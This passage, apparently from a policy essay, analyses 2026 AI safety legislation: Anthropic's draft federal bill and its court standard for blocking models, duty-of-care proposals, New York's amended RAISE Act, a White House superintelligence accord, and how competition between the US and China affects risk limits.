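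Fifty casualties is a low threshold for severity, and a catastrophe would far exceed it. The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet. The Commerce Department would also have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public.

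This is a looser benefit test than the one Anthropic applies to itself. Under its own policy, Anthropic weighs benefits from the world's point of view, whereas the draft counts the developer's losses directly. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a model on the market. The omission is odd, but it may matter less than it seems, because the department would already have to prove the danger, and American judges usually look at the harm on both sides before they grant an injunction.

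Hashim thinks the draft shows a company defending itself against a government that had already targeted it. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and officials who might use a safety law against it. But a court can guard against that abuse without the balancing clause or such a demanding standard of imminence. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the bill's wording on state laws. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he added that the ideas about pacing were too new for the company to have settled whether it could turn them into policy language. By November Amodei was saying that any federal law should primarily be a floor that states could build on, which is closer to what Williams and Freund had asked for.

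### Duties of care, New York and the White House

Ordinary legal phrases such as "duty of care" can also introduce benefit weighing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and Washington the power to block unsafe models. American courts often judge whether somebody took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would have prevented, much as the benefit test does. They ask whether the defendant should have added a safeguard, and much less often whether the whole activity should have stopped. A developer that had taken every affordable precaution might therefore meet the duty even if its model's remaining risk was still intolerable, which is the case the Seoul promise covers. Lawsuits are also of little use if a catastrophe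 leaves no one alive to bring them.

New York came close to enacting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" would probably have let courts consider benefits, but the act would still have banned some releases. The amended version dropped that ban. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the amended act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company can comply while running a very high risk if it is open about its procedures.

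The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has even less to do with limits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which concern how a company checks its own work. As reported, the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop and no test for weighing benefits. Audits can still make existing limits harder to ignore, and the White House has told the companies to hire auditors by the end of December. But an audit that finds a company followed its own framework does not show whether the framework permits too much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no binding rules, although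 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### The same argument between countries

An American law cannot bind a Chinese developer, so the argument against a company stopping alone also applies to a country. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If American developers are six months ahead, a law that delays them by four months leaves them two months ahead, but a nine-month delay puts a Chinese developer three months ahead. A regulator in Washington considering the longer delay faces the same choice as the careful developer in the first example.

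A developer can delay for as long as its lead over rivals lasts, and governments can extend that lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which slow Chinese developers, while seeking a safety agreement with China. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared limit.

A regulator may also be wrong to assume that foreign developers are less careful than domestic ones, just as a company may be wrong to assume this of its rivals. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that Chinese developers were having second thoughts like those in the United States, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines are stricter on paper than what several American companies have promised. Officials in Beijing can make the same mistake about American developers. If each government then judges its own country's models only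 by the risk they add to the risk from the other's, total risk can rise, as it did in the case of two companies.
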